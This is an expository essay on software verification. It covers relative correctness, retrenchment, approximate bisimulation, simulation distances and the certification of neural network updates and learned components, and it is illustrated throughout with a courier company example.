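Ali Mili and several colleagues have developed an order for program repair that is stricter than a comparison of averages but weaker than refinement. Khaireddine, Zakharchenko and colleagues note in *Toward a theory of program repair* that programs typically have about a dozen faults per thousand lines. Fixing one fault usually leaves the program incorrect, so the fixed version fails the test S ⊑ Q, even though it is clearly better than before.

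The competence domain of a program P, for a specification R, is the set of starting states for which R requires a result and P delivers an acceptable one. A deterministic program Q is more correct than P with respect to R if Q's competence domain contains all of P's, even if the two domains are equal. The courier company's old model has a competence domain of 900 trips and the new one has 930, but neither domain contains the other, so neither model is more correct.

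Q does not have to give the same answers as P. Shortest and Quiet, for example, are equally correct with respect to Find. *Program Derivation by Correctness Enhancements* (Diallo, Ghardallou and colleagues, 2016) gives an example with two natural numbers x and y. The specification requires only that the final value of x be the sum of the two. Program P repeatedly adds 1 to x and subtracts 1 from y until y is 0. The program x := x + y is just as correct, but it does not refine P, because P also guarantees that y ends at 0. The program x := x + y; y := 0 does refine P, though the specification does not require the second assignment.

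For deterministic programs and answers that are simply right or wrong, the three orders differ in how many specifications and input distributions they cover.

| Q ranks at least as high as P in | if Q succeeds at least as often for |
|---|---|
| a performance ordering | one specification and one distribution |
| relative correctness | one specification and every distribution |
| refinement | every specification and every distribution |

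The second row follows from the definition. If Q succeeds wherever P does, Q's success rate can't be lower under any distribution. If there is an input on which P succeeds and Q fails, P ranks higher under the distribution that always draws that input. The third row relies on the result that Q refines P exactly when Q is more correct than P for every specification. Benabdelali, Labed Jilani and colleagues (2018) use this result to explain their approach in *Programming Without Refinement*.

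Diallo and colleagues ask why a developer should have to satisfy every specification when the customer has only one. They propose starting from abort, which is never correct, and replacing it with successively more correct programs. Benabdelali and colleagues built a program that wraps text into lines this way. Their five versions handled about 4%, 9%, 10%, 90% and 100% of 3,000 random test inputs. In an ordinary refinement chain, only the last step has to be executable, but here every version runs, so a developer who needs only 90% can stop at the fourth.

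Benabdelali and colleagues acknowledge that this method gives up modularity. In refinement, a design decision is settled once it has been proved sound, but here much of the new code must be verified again at every step. Code that runs after P and needs y to be 0 will also fail if someone replaces P with x := x + y.

A more correct part can even make a system worse. Suppose the company's fallback stores only which 100 trips the old model gets wrong, without their correct classes. Since there are two classes, fast and slow, the system can reverse the model's answer on those trips and be right every time. A new model that keeps all 900 successes and corrects 50 of the errors is more correct than the old one, but the system reverses its 50 new correct answers, and overall accuracy falls from 100% to 95%.

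### A specification for "no worse than the incumbent"

A deterministic incumbent P can't justify its own replacement, but we can use it to write a looser specification. Let p(x) be the answer that P gives on input x. The candidate reads x and puts its answer in y:

NoWorse(P) = y : [true, score(x, y) ≥ score(x, p(x))].

This is an ordinary specification statement, and it is feasible because P satisfies it. By Morgan's single check, NoWorse(P) ⊑ Q holds exactly when Q always terminates, leaves x unchanged and scores at least as high as P on every input. If an answer can only be right or wrong, this condition is relative correctness plus the requirement that Q always terminates. Benabdelali and colleagues obtain a similar specification by keeping the part of P's behavior that R requires and dropping the rest, which they call projection.

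Suppose the company installs Q under this specification and then uses Q as the new standard. Any answer that scores at least as high as Q's also scores at least as high as P's, so

NoWorse(P) ⊑ NoWorse(Q).

The standard therefore never falls on any input, however many times the company replaces its program. If shorter routes score higher, NoWorse allows the company to replace Longest with Shortest but not Shortest with Longest, whereas Find allows both replacements.

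It also rules out Quiet once Shortest is in use, because no route can score higher than the shortest one and the old-town route scores lower. If instead every route of at most 10 km scores 1 and every other route scores 0, all three programs score the same whenever such a route exists. A finer score therefore allows fewer changes. The choice of score also affects how large a loss appears. In *RAGFlip*, Irankhah and Arif (2026) studied programs that search for passages to answer questions, and replaced BM25, a formula based on shared words, with a neural network called BGE. On HotpotQA, whose questions draw on several passages, BGE lost 2.2% of BM25's successes when success required at least one relevant passage in the top ten, and 13.7% when it required all of them.

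If designers used NoWorse to prove a property of a system built around the old model, that property still holds for any replacement that satisfies NoWorse. The proof for the system with the list of correct classes requires only that the model be right on the 900 trips where the old one was right, which NoWorse guarantees. The reversing fallback works only if the old model's errors stay errors. NoWorse does not guarantee this, and no one would want a specification that required a new model to repeat those errors.

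The requirement is very strict for learned components. None of Sheng and Lu's five updates met it on any of their six benchmarks, and the lowest loss was the 2.6% in the table above. Irankhah and Arif found negative flips in every upgrade from BM25 to a neural network. Even changing one numerical setting of BM25 made it lose 20 or 23 of its 1,600 successes on the Natural Questions set. These developers were not trying to avoid flips, but avoiding every flip would be hard even for developers who tried. If each of the company's 900 correct trips had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of flipping, the probability of no flips would be about 41%. For 9,000 trips, it would be about 0.01%.

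A company also cannot easily tell whether a candidate meets the requirement, because it would need the right answer for every possible trip. If it tests 1,000 fresh trips and finds no negative flips, it can conclude with 95% confidence only that the flip rate is below about 0.3%.

Researchers have tried to train models toward this goal. According to *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026), Xie and colleagues wrote the update as an optimization problem in which the negative flip rate must be zero or below a fixed limit. To make the problem trainable, they relaxed the limit into an extra term that rewards the new model for imitating the old one, which discourages negative flips but does not rule them out. Cacioli cites an adapter that reduced negative flips by up to 40%, leaving at least 60% of them.

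Protecting old answers can also make a model less accurate. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) describes earlier work that penalized new mistakes more heavily during training and found a trade-off between compatibility and accuracy. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* notes that protecting the old classes can leave the model poorly fitted to the new ones.

A more reliable way to satisfy NoWorse is to keep the old program and use the new one only where the old one fails. This works if a computer can check the answers. The courier company can run its old route finder, measure the route and run the new finder only if the route exceeds 10 km. Search programs return lists, so their results can also be combined. Irankhah and Arif combined the top ten passages from the old and new programs, which necessarily keeps every old success but can double the text that the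 next program has to process.

A trip classifier has to give a single answer, and nobody can check it when the trip begins. A perfect chooser between the two networks would be right on 950 of the 1,000 trips, but it would have to know which network was right on each trip. Sheng and Lu tested an imperfect chooser that sent the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model, judging risk by signals such as the new model's confidence or the difference between the two models' probabilities. In the three cases they report, the signals that compared the two models changed overall accuracy by −0.3, 0 and +1.8 percentage points. Going back to the old model fixed some flips but also lost answers that only the new model had right.

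### When to accept losses

Insisting on no losses can be a poor bargain. On Natural Questions, BM25 found a relevant passage for 1,600 of 3,452 questions and BGE for 2,777. BGE gained 1,274 questions and lost 97. A company that applied NoWorse without paying for longer lists would have to reject it. Irankhah and Arif also merged the two rankings into one list of ten passages, which reduced the losses to 23 but also reduced the gains to 896. The merged list thus saved 74 old successes and gave up 378 new ones. If all questions matter equally, BGE alone is the better choice. (The price is not inevitable. On HotpotQA, taking passages alternately from the two rankings reduced the losses and raised the net gain.)

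For the trip classifier, let g be the value of correcting an old error and c the harm done by a new one. The update is worthwhile if 50·g > 20·c, that is, if c is less than 2.5 times g. Accuracy treats g and c as equal. With the list of correct classes in place, g is 0 because the system already handles those trips, so the update is harmful if new errors do any harm at all. In Bansal's experiment, new errors probably did more harm than old ones, because workers had learned when to press the button for the old errors but not for the new ones.

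The losses can also fall unevenly on customers. A customer whose trips resemble the whole test set benefits from the update, because the chance of a correct answer rises from 90% to 93%. But if all 20 negative flips are trips to the harbor, a customer who sends parcels only there may be worse off every day. A company that accepts losses should therefore check which inputs flipped before it relies on the average.

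The company can also apply both standards at once. Suppose the old model correctly classifies 40 regular hospital deliveries, and a mistake on any of them would be serious. The company can require the new model to classify those 40 correctly and judge it by average accuracy on the other trips. Because the network is deterministic and the list is short, the company can prove that the model meets the requirement for the hospital deliveries by running it on all 40 inputs, and it can repeat this check with every update.

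## Components that never strictly meet the specification: retrenchment and approximate refinement

An 8-bit counter can hold only whole numbers from 0 to 255. Suppose each courier's handheld device uses one to count the parcels delivered that day, and the specification is ordinary addition of natural numbers. After 200 parcels in the morning and 100 in the afternoon, the specification requires a total of 300, which the counter can't hold. Some processors wrap around and store 300 − 256 = 44. Others use saturating addition, which stores the maximum, 255, and can set a flag to signal the overflow. Neither kind of addition refines the specification, because neither guarantees a total of 300.

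The company could add a precondition that the total stays at or below 255. The device would then refine the specification, but the specification would no longer cover a busy day. *Engineering and theoretical underpinnings of retrenchment* (Banach, Poppleton and colleagues, 2007) gives further reasons why engineers can't always repair a specification this way. The customer may refuse the change because the same document is also used for certification. And if the specification has to serve two devices with different limits, there may be no single version that suits both.

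### The three clauses of a retrenchment

Retrenchment, which Banach and Poppleton introduced in *Retrenchment* (1998), leaves the specification alone and adds a statement of where and how the device may depart from it. It builds on forward simulation, in which a coupling invariant I links abstract and concrete states and every concrete step needs a matching abstract step. Each operation gets three clauses:

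- The within clause P limits the comparison to certain inputs and starting states.
- The output clause O relates the two outputs when the step restores the coupling invariant.
- The concedes clause C, or concession, describes what may happen instead.

Let u and v be the abstract and concrete states before a step, i and j the inputs, and o and p the outputs. A prime marks the state after the step, and abs and conc hold for the steps that the two systems can take. The proof obligation is

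I(u, v) and P and conc(v, j, v′, p) implies, for some u′ and o,

abs(u, i, u′, o) and ((I(u′, v′) and O) or C).

As in refinement, the coupling invariant must also link every concrete starting state to an abstract one. If P only requires equal inputs, O only requires equal outputs, and C is always false, the retrenchment is an ordinary refinement.

For the parcel counter, let a be the exact total and c the stored number. The abstract operation Add(i) changes a to a + i and outputs the new total. The concrete Add(j) stores c + j or 255, whichever is smaller, and outputs the stored number with a flag, which is 1 if c + j exceeds 255 and 0 otherwise. The clauses are:

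- I: a = c.
- P: i = j.
- O: the two totals are equal and the flag is 0.
- C: a′ > 255, c′ = 255 and the flag is 1.

Both counters start at 0, so I holds at the start. Now suppose a = c and i = j, so a + i = c + j. If this sum is at most 255, the device stores and outputs it with flag 0, so I and O hold after the step. If it is larger, the device stores 255 and sets the flag to 1, while a′ exceeds 255, so C holds. This proves the obligation. The sum 200 + 100 falls under the second case, with a′ = 300 and c′ = 255.

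A processor that stores 44 and sets no flag fails the same obligation, because 44 satisfies neither I nor C.

The company could also add c + j ≤ 255 to P. It would then need no concession, but the proof wouldn't cover overflow. Sometimes a case has to be excluded. Banach and colleagues' main example is an unlimited collection of numbers, implemented as a queue that holds at most ten. If someone tries to remove a number from an empty queue, the concrete system reports an error, but the abstract one has no matching step. The within clause therefore has to exclude this case.

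### What users can infer

Under refinement, users can rely on everything they proved from the specification without knowing which program is running, whereas under retrenchment they have to read the clauses to see what still holds. If the parcel total was exact before the step, users know that it is still exact when the flag is 0, but when the flag is 1 they know only that the exact total exceeds 255.

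The proviso matters when operations run in sequence. Suppose the device can also subtract returned parcels, and 60 of the 300 come back. The exact total is now 240, but the device computes 255 − 60 = 195 and sets the flag to 0, because this step caused no overflow. The proof for subtraction is still correct, but it assumes a = c, which the earlier overflow made false. Refinement avoids this problem because every step restores the coupling invariant for the next one.

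The queue has the same problem. When it is full and an eleventh number arrives, it enters an overflow state and needs a reset. The abstract collection has no reset and holds all eleven numbers. The two runs match until the overflow, and a new match can begin once the queue is empty again, but nothing connects the abstract states before and after the gap.

One remedy for the parcel counter is a flag that, once raised, stays at 1 until the courier resets both totals to 0 the next morning. The condition "if the flag is 0, then a = c" then holds after every step, and users can trust any total that comes with flag 0. The device refines a looser specification, which permits either the exact total or a raised flag. However, a device that always raises the flag also refines this specification. To exclude such a device, the specification has to define when the flag may be raised, which means including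 the limit of 255 again.

Retrenchments also become harder to use when a development has several stages. Every stage in a chain of refinements ends with the coupling invariant, so there is only one case, however long the chain is. A retrenchment stage can end with either the coupling invariant or a concession, so ten stages have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, only one of which is free of concessions. Banach and colleagues warn that such cases multiply quickly and that many are unproductive.

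### Can a concession excuse anything?

A sufficiently broad concession can justify almost any program. For example, a counter that always shows 7 is acceptable if its concession is "the device shows 7, whatever the total". Banach and colleagues acknowledge this and give a method, the default retrenchment, that relates almost any two systems by collecting all their mismatches in the concession.

They reply that an extreme concession is at least explicit, since it is part of the retrenchment, and that someone still has to prove the obligation. They compare retrenchment to natural language, which is useful even though people can also use it to babble. An engineer who installs a saturating counter departs from the addition of natural numbers, whether or not anyone writes this down. A concession records the departure in a form that a colleague can review and a proof checker can test. Poppleton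 and Banach, in *Structuring Retrenchments in B by Decomposition*, make the record more precise by splitting a coarse retrenchment into finer ones, which can separate behavior that refines the specification from behavior that refines it only approximately or not at all.

The Mondex electronic purse is a well-known industrial case. According to Banach, Poppleton and colleagues, in *Retrenching the Purse*, its verification by refinement was the first to achieve level E6 under ITSEC, a European standard for computer security. But the need for strict refinement led the developers to treat several modeling questions less than ideally. *Retrenching the Purse* takes up one of them, which is that a real purse has only finitely many sequence numbers.

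The reply is convincing for retrenchment as documentation, but it does not make retrenchment a safe rule for accepting new programs. If every candidate may bring its own concession, the company could install the counter that always shows 7. To prevent this, the company would have to fix the clauses before it sees the candidates, just as it fixes the specification S in the acceptance rule. A concession that is always true would then exclude no program, like the specification abort.

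### Approximate bisimulation

Banach and colleagues note that "almost refinement" suggests a degree of nearness, which their obligation does not measure. For example, the parcel counter's concession treats an exact total of 256 the same as one of 10,000. When outputs are numbers, a tolerance can express the difference.

Two systems are bisimilar if each can match every step of the other with the same outputs. *Approximately bisimilar symbolic models for incrementally stable switched systems* (2008) describes equality of outputs as a strong requirement for systems whose outputs have a distance between them, and adopts a relaxed version that Girard and Pappas introduced in 2007. For a tolerance ε, a relation R between the states of two systems is an ε-approximate bisimulation if the following holds for every linked pair of states:

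1. Their outputs differ by at most ε.
2. For every step of the first system, the second has a step with the same input, and R links the two new states.
3. The same is true with the two systems exchanged.

Because R links the new states too, the outputs stay within ε of each other for the whole run, however long it lasts.

Suppose the courier company carries medicine in a cooled box and models the box's temperature x with the update x := 0.5·x + u once a minute, where the input u combines the effects of the cooling unit and the outside air. A cheap monitor updates its own value y with the same formula but rounds the result to the nearest tenth of a degree. Let R link x and y if they differ by at most 0.1. Each step halves the difference and rounding adds at most 0.05, so the new difference is at most 0.5·0.1 + 0.05 = 0.1. R is therefore a 0.1-approximate bisimulation. If the medicine must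 stay at or below 8 degrees, it is enough to prove that the monitor's value never exceeds 7.9.

The example works because the factor 0.5 shrinks old errors. With a factor of 1, the bound would grow by 0.05 every minute and reach one degree after 20 minutes.

There are versions for other kinds of mismatch. *Approximate Bisimulation and Discretization of Hybrid CSP* (2016) adds a second tolerance for time.

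### Simulation distances

For systems that output symbols instead of numbers, one can count how often the implementation breaks the specification. *Simulation distances* (Černý, Henzinger and Radhakrishna, 2012) defines such a count through a game. One player chooses the implementation's steps, and the other has to match them with steps of the specification. The second player may cheat by taking a permitted step but outputting a different symbol. The correctness distance is the long-run share of steps on which the first player can force the second to cheat.

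In their example, a specification allows at most two b's in a row. If b stands for a trip and a for a break, a courier may make at most two trips without a break. The distances for three schedules that violate this rule are:

| Schedule, repeated forever | Correctness distance |
|---|---|
| Trips only | 1/3 |
| Three trips, one break | 1/4 |
| Four trips, one break | 1/5 |

Černý and colleagues point out that, surprisingly, four trips in a row score better than three. Both schedules force one cheat per cycle, but the cycle with four trips is longer, so its average is lower. This distance is the wrong measure if the company wants to prevent exhaustion. A schedule that breaks the rule only once has distance 0, because a single cheat adds nothing to a long-run average. A discounted distance, which gives more weight to early errors, would count it.

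A second measure, the robustness distance, compares correct systems by how often they could make an error without violating the specification. Lower values are better. For sending data over a noisy channel, the distance is 1 without error correction, 6/7 for a code that tolerates one wrong bit in seven, and 2/3 for a method that sends every bit three times.

### Drift over many replacements

Closeness, unlike refinement, is not transitive, which is how three replacements that each added 1 km could break the 10 km limit. Making each change smaller only increases the number of replacements it takes to break a limit. Suppose the trip classifier outputs a score from 0 to 1, where 0 means certainly fast and 1 means certainly slow, and the company accepts a new version if no trip's score differs by more than 0.01 from its score in the previous version. Then 100 accepted updates could raise one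 trip's score from 0 to 1, 0.01 at a time.

From the individual comparisons, one can conclude only that the distance from the first version to the last is at most the sum of the distances between successive versions, here 100·0.01 = 1. This is the triangle inequality, which Černý and colleagues also prove for their distances. The total distance may be smaller than the sum because later changes may cancel earlier ones, but the comparisons don't guarantee this.

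The company can prevent drift by comparing every candidate with the first version, P₀. If p₀(x) is the score that P₀ gives to trip x, the requirement is an ordinary specification statement:

Near(P₀) = y : [true, |y − p₀(x)| ≤ 0.01].

A candidate that refines Near(P₀) stays within 0.01 of P₀, however many versions came before it. Any two accepted versions therefore differ by at most 0.02. The tolerance is now part of a fixed specification, so the acceptance rule applies as before.

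But a fixed reference also preserves its own errors. If P₀ gives 0.3 to a trip that is certainly slow, every later version has to score that trip between 0.29 and 0.31. The correct answer is a better reference when someone can write it down. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (2025) covers networks that imitate a known function f. To certify a network N, the method exhaustively searches a region for an input x at which f(x) and N(x) differ by more than ε. If it finds no such input, none exists in that region. New versions can then move closer to f, as long as they stay within ε of it.

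### Errors in a chain of components

Small differences can also add up within a single system. Suppose component f passes its result to component g, and the company replaces them with f* and g*, each within ε of the original. Suppose also that g magnifies a difference between two inputs by a factor of at most L. Then g*(f*(x)) is within ε of g(f*(x)), which in turn is within L·ε of g(f(x)). The total error is at most ε + L·ε. Each further component of this kind multiplies the previous error by at most L and adds at most ε, so for n components the bound is

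ε·(1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹).

With ε = 0.01, this gives:

| Components | L = 0.5 | L = 1 | L = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 10.23 |
| 20 | 0.02 | 0.20 | about 10,486 |

A tolerance that is harmless for one component may therefore be useless for a long chain. Some components have no finite L. For example, a dispatcher that promises delivery within the hour only if the estimated time is at most 60 minutes will promise it at 60 minutes but not at 60.01.

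The argument also requires g* to be close to g on the inputs that f* produces, which may lie outside the region where anyone compared g* with g. In connected systems, one component's slightly wrong output becomes another's input, so *Compositional Approximately Bisimilar Abstractions of Interconnected Systems* (2022) relaxes approximate bisimulation to let the inputs of the two systems differ too.

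For a learned component, nobody knows L in advance, but a verifier can sometimes bound the effect of an input error. Fukuda and colleagues verify a global robustness property, which requires that any two inputs in the region that differ by at most ε give outputs that differ by at most δ. If a network has this property for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.03, an error of 0.01 in its input changes its output by at most 0.03.

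### Neural networks that agree within a tolerance

Two networks are ε-equivalent on a region if their outputs differ by less than ε for every input there. They may still classify an input differently when two classes are nearly tied. Teuber and colleagues note that pruning a network invariably changes its behavior, so identical classification on a large region is typically impossible to prove. Earlier work therefore proved equivalence only on small regions, such as those around individual data points.

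Their weaker property requires the same classification only where the old network's confidence is at least a chosen threshold δ, with δ ≥ 0.5. Networks compute confidences from raw scores, and a confidence of at least δ implies that the highest score exceeds every other by at least ln(δ/(1 − δ)). For δ = 0.9, this gap is about 2.2, so an update that changes every raw score by less than 1.1 can't change the classification. If no raw score changes by more than 0.01, the two networks agree wherever the old one is at least 50.5% confident.

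In retrenchment terms, the confidence threshold is a within clause that excludes low-confidence inputs from the proof. Without those inputs, the property can hold on much larger regions. Teuber and colleagues' tool certified 327% more benchmark queries of this kind than the general verifier α,β-CROWN. But as with any fixed reference, the new network has to repeat the old one's confident mistakes.

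Quantization resembles the 8-bit counter. It stores a neural network's numbers as small integers so that the network needs fewer computing resources to run. After each hidden layer, a quantized network rounds every value to a whole number and clamps it to the available range, which is 0 to 255 for unsigned 8-bit numbers. Clamping at the upper end is saturation without a flag. Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, compute proven bounds on the difference between the outputs of the original and quantized networks. They enclose the possible values of both networks in zonotopes, geometric shapes that represent how errors in different values are related. Treating rounding and clamping as a single operation gives tighter bounds than handling one after the other.

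Debbas and colleagues tested the method on ACAS Xu, a set of networks for aircraft collision avoidance, using boxes of inputs around given points. For the two smallest box sizes, their more precise variant gave bounds about 70 to 85% narrower than those from the symbolic method of QEBVerif, an earlier tool, and took 65 to 80% less time. For larger boxes, QEBVerif's bounds were narrower. A simpler variant was on average almost 300 times as fast as QEBVerif's method, and its bounds were reasonable but wider than those of the precise variant.

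Such boxes cover little of the input space. The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs, so a box that spans a fifth of each input's range contains 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%, of all possible inputs. The proof gives no bound on the error outside the boxes.

A guarantee can cover a larger region if it allows exceptions. *SimCert* (2026) compares a network with its compressed version and computes lower and upper bounds on the probability that their outputs differ by at most ε. It can also search for the largest box on which this probability stays above a chosen level. The result depends on the assumed distribution of inputs within the box, and a rare input may still produce a large difference.

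For large language models, comparisons within a tolerance are usually tests. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* describes TTrace, a tool for finding bugs in distributed training. It compares intermediate results with those of a trusted implementation and uses a tolerance to distinguish programming errors from ordinary rounding. This gives empirical evidence for the runs tested, but does not bound the difference between the implementations on other inputs.

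## Can a learned skill be written as a specification?

Every tolerance and concession compares a network with something: exact addition, a known function, an older network. For many learned components no such standard exists, and a skeptic can turn this into an argument against using refinement for them at all:

1. A proof of S ⊑ Q needs a specification S that someone has stated independently of Q.
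2. Developers train a component when nobody can write such a specification.
3. Therefore refinement cannot certify a learned skill.

The first premise is sound. If the company could read S off the candidate itself, the proof would be empty, because every program refines itself. (NoWorse is independent of the candidate, but it only passes on what the incumbent already gets right.)

Some researchers support the second premise. *Deep Learning & Software Engineering* (2020), a survey of research directions, reports the view that deep learning models are "inherently unspecifiable" and agrees that they can't be specified completely. It recommends partial specifications, which state conditions that any correct model must meet.

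But developers train a network because they don't know how to write an algorithm for the task, and they may still be able to say what a right answer is. A mathematician may have no idea how to prove a conjecture and still recognize a valid proof. Whether the premise holds therefore depends on the task.

### Answers that a program can check

Suppose a program can decide whether y is a valid answer to x. The specification can then demand a valid answer or an open refusal:

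Answer = y : [true, valid(x, y) or y = refuse].

Let L be a network that proposes answers. A small program, the wrapper, runs L for a limited time and checks the proposal. It returns the proposal if the check succeeds and "refuse" otherwise. The wrapper refines Answer whatever the weights of L are, so the company could retrain L every night without a new proof. The proof requires only that the check is correct, that the wrapper stops L when the time is up, and that L can't alter x or the check.

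This contradicts the skeptic's conclusion in one respect, because the certified program may return answers that no hand-written algorithm could have found. However, the proof would be equally valid if L produced random text.

A proof can make a hard-to-check answer easy to check. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train networks to supply both the answer and the proof. A self-proving model gives an answer and then responds to queries from a verifier, which is a short human-written program. The verifier must be sound, meaning that for every input and every wrong answer, no model, however powerful, can make it accept with probability above some small number s. If the verifier accepts a model's answer with probability β on inputs drawn from some distribution, the answer is correct with probability at least β − s, because the verifier accepts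 a wrong answer with probability at most s.

Their experiment uses the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 48 and 57 the answer is 3, and a proof consists of the numbers 6 and −5, because

6·48 − 5·57 = 288 − 285 = 3.

Any number that divides both 48 and 57 also divides the left-hand side, so it divides 3. No common divisor can therefore be larger than 3, and the verifier only has to confirm that 3 divides both numbers.

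Amit and colleagues trained a small language model of 6.3 million parameters on numbers up to 10,000 and tested it on 1,000 new pairs.

| Training data and method | Right answer | Right answer with valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Answers and proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Answers and proofs, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers, proofs and intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

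Reinforcement learning rewarded the model whenever the verifier accepted. It took four million iterations, while the other methods took 100,000. The intermediate steps came from Euclid's algorithm, the standard method for this task. However many steps the model was given, it proved more pairs than that number of steps could have solved, so it did more than copy them.

The verifier in this experiment never accepts a wrong answer, so the last model in the table makes no errors when the verifier is attached. However, it then refuses on 4% of pairs, including 2.6% of all pairs where its answer was right and only the proof failed. The model trained on answers alone never refuses, but it is wrong on about one pair in 500, and nothing indicates which answers are wrong. A user who can tolerate that error rate might reasonably prefer this model.

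Soundness holds for every input and every model, so a refinement proof can use it. The 96% is an average over a distribution of pairs, so it is a statistical specification, and only tests support it. The method is also limited in practice because Amit and colleagues need a separately trained model for each task.

### The refusal problem

A program that always refuses satisfies Answer too. The obvious repair is to require an answer whenever there is one:

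Solve = y : [some valid answer to x exists, valid(x, y)].

For mathematical proofs, Solve is feasible even without learning. A program can check every possible text in order of length, and it will reach a proof if one exists. This may take longer than the age of the universe, but weakest preconditions don't account for running time. If the company bounds the running time in the postcondition, Solve becomes infeasible, because the shortest proofs of some theorems are too long to print within the limit.

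Unlike exhaustive search, a good mathematician finds proofs soon enough and often enough to be useful. A specification can require that everything a program returns is valid, but how often the program succeeds on problems people care about depends on the problems and has to be measured.

In February 2026, OpenAI tried all ten problems in First Proof, a research-level mathematics challenge. The set was fixed in advance, so anyone could count successes, but the proofs were informal, and OpenAI conceded in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, at least five attempts were likely correct, and experts found an error in one that OpenAI had been confident about.

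In August OpenAI published solutions to ten open problems. This time it formalized all ten in Lean, a proof assistant, and Quartz (2026) reported that no unproved steps remained. This is strong evidence that the solutions are valid. But as Willison (2026) remarked, OpenAI did not say how many problems it had paid to attempt without solving.

On October 6, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. About 42% of the main results have a Lean formalization, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others. Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) reports that the mathematicians OpenAI consulted about the release did not endorse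 the proofs.

Dividing 722 or 372 by 4,000 also doesn't give a success rate. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems, but according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the 722 manuscripts are those OpenAI judged significant enough to publish. The model may have solved problems that OpenAI left out, and a family can contain several proofs of one result. Lean also doesn't check whether a theorem is new or important, or whether its formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript.

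The share that a computer can check will probably grow, because formalization now takes much less time. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, recalls a rule of thumb from 2005 that formalizing one page of an undergraduate textbook takes forty hours of work. At that rate, OpenAI's 166-page paper would take 6,640 hours, or 132,800 if, as Cook guesses, a research page takes 20 times as long. OpenAI needed 17 hours to verify the proof in Lean. As formalization gets faster, the skeptic's second premise becomes false for more of mathematics.

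### The best answer or a good enough one

In other tasks people can state formally not only which answers are valid but which are better. Mu and Oliveira (2010), in *Programming from Galois Connections*, study specifications that contain a superlative, such as "the largest number" or "the earliest schedule". They split each one into an easy part S, which describes the candidates, and a hard part R, which ranks them. Their shrink operator combines the two. The specification S ↾ R permits result y for input x exactly when

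- S permits y for x, and
- y is at least as good, according to R, as every z that S permits for x.

For 17 ÷ 5 in whole numbers, the easy part requires a number z with 5·z ≤ 17, which allows 0, 1, 2 and 3. Preferring larger numbers shrinks these options to 3. Shrinking Find by length leaves only the shortest routes. If several are equally short, any of them is allowed.

Shrinking only removes results, so S ↾ R refines S (S ⊑ S ↾ R) as long as every input has a best candidate. A formal objective therefore gives a specification like any other, and the skeptic's second premise fails here too. However, it is difficult to write a program that meets this specification.

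Some skills are easy to specify. Mu and Oliveira derive a program that gives each task in a project its earliest possible start time. In their example, tasks a, b, c and d take 1, 5, 10 and 20 units of time, b has to wait for a, and c has to wait for b and d. The program starts a and d at 0, b at 1 and c at 20. It can schedule the tasks one at a time because starting a task earlier never delays another. This assumes that any number of tasks can run at once.

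The courier company has three couriers. One morning it has seven trips, which take 50, 50, 40, 40, 30, 30 and 30 minutes, and it wants the last courier back as early as possible. A simple rule is to assign the trips from longest to shortest, giving each to the courier with the least work so far. The table compares the resulting plan with two others.

| Plan | Courier A | Courier B | Courier C | Last return |
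|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 50, 30, 30 | 50, 30 | 40, 40 | 110 min |
| Second plan | 50, 50 | 40, 40 | 30, 30, 30 | 100 min |
| Third plan | 50, 40 | 50, 40 | 30, 30, 30 | 90 min |

Let Within(c) be the specification "assign every trip once, with the last return after at most c minutes". By the law that permits stronger postconditions,

Within(110) ⊑ Within(100) ⊑ Within(90).

The company can show that a plan meets one of these bounds by adding up a few numbers, whether the plan came from a network or a person. Each time someone finds a better plan, the company can tighten the bound.

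Proving that a plan is the best means showing that no other plan is better. Seven trips and three couriers allow 3⁷ = 2,187 assignments, and 40 trips allow about 10¹⁹. Some methods avoid checking most of them, but the general problem, with any number of couriers, is NP-hard, and no known algorithm solves every large instance in reasonable time. A particular case may still have a shortcut. Here the trips add up to 270 minutes, so three couriers need at least 90, and the third plan is optimal because it takes exactly 90. With four trips of 50 minutes, the same calculation gives a lower limit of 67 minutes, but one courier has to make two trips, which takes 100.

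Within(80) would be a miracle for these seven trips, so a program for arbitrary lists needs a bound that depends on the list. The simple rule supplies one. Suppose there are m couriers, and let t be the length of the trip that ends last. When the rule assigned that trip, its courier had the least work, at most an equal share of all the other trips. The last return therefore comes after at most

(total − t)/m + t, which is no more than total/m + (1 − 1/m)·longest.

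For the seven trips this is about 123 minutes. A specification with this bound is feasible for every list and needs no refusal clause, so a program that always refuses no longer satisfies it. The company can run both the simple rule and a learned scheduler, discard the scheduler's plan if it is invalid or late, and return the best remaining plan. The refusal problem disappears wherever an ordinary algorithm can supply an acceptable answer, and the learned component then affects only how far the result improves on the bound.

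### Tasks whose truth lies in the world

The company also wants a network that can tell from a photo whether a parcel is damaged. Let p be the photo, d the true condition of the parcel and y the answer. The specification

y : [true, y = d]

takes one line, and the assignment y := d would satisfy it. But the network can read only p. Suppose two parcels look identical in their photos and one has a hole in the back. A deterministic network gives the same answer for both, so it is wrong about one of them. No program that sees only the photo can meet this specification.

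The company could restrict the precondition to photos that show enough to determine the answer. To prove anything from that precondition, a verifier would need a formula that connects patterns of pixels with holes and dents. Anyone who had the formula could in principle compute the answers from it, and the company would not have needed to train a network. The skeptic's second premise is right for this kind of task.

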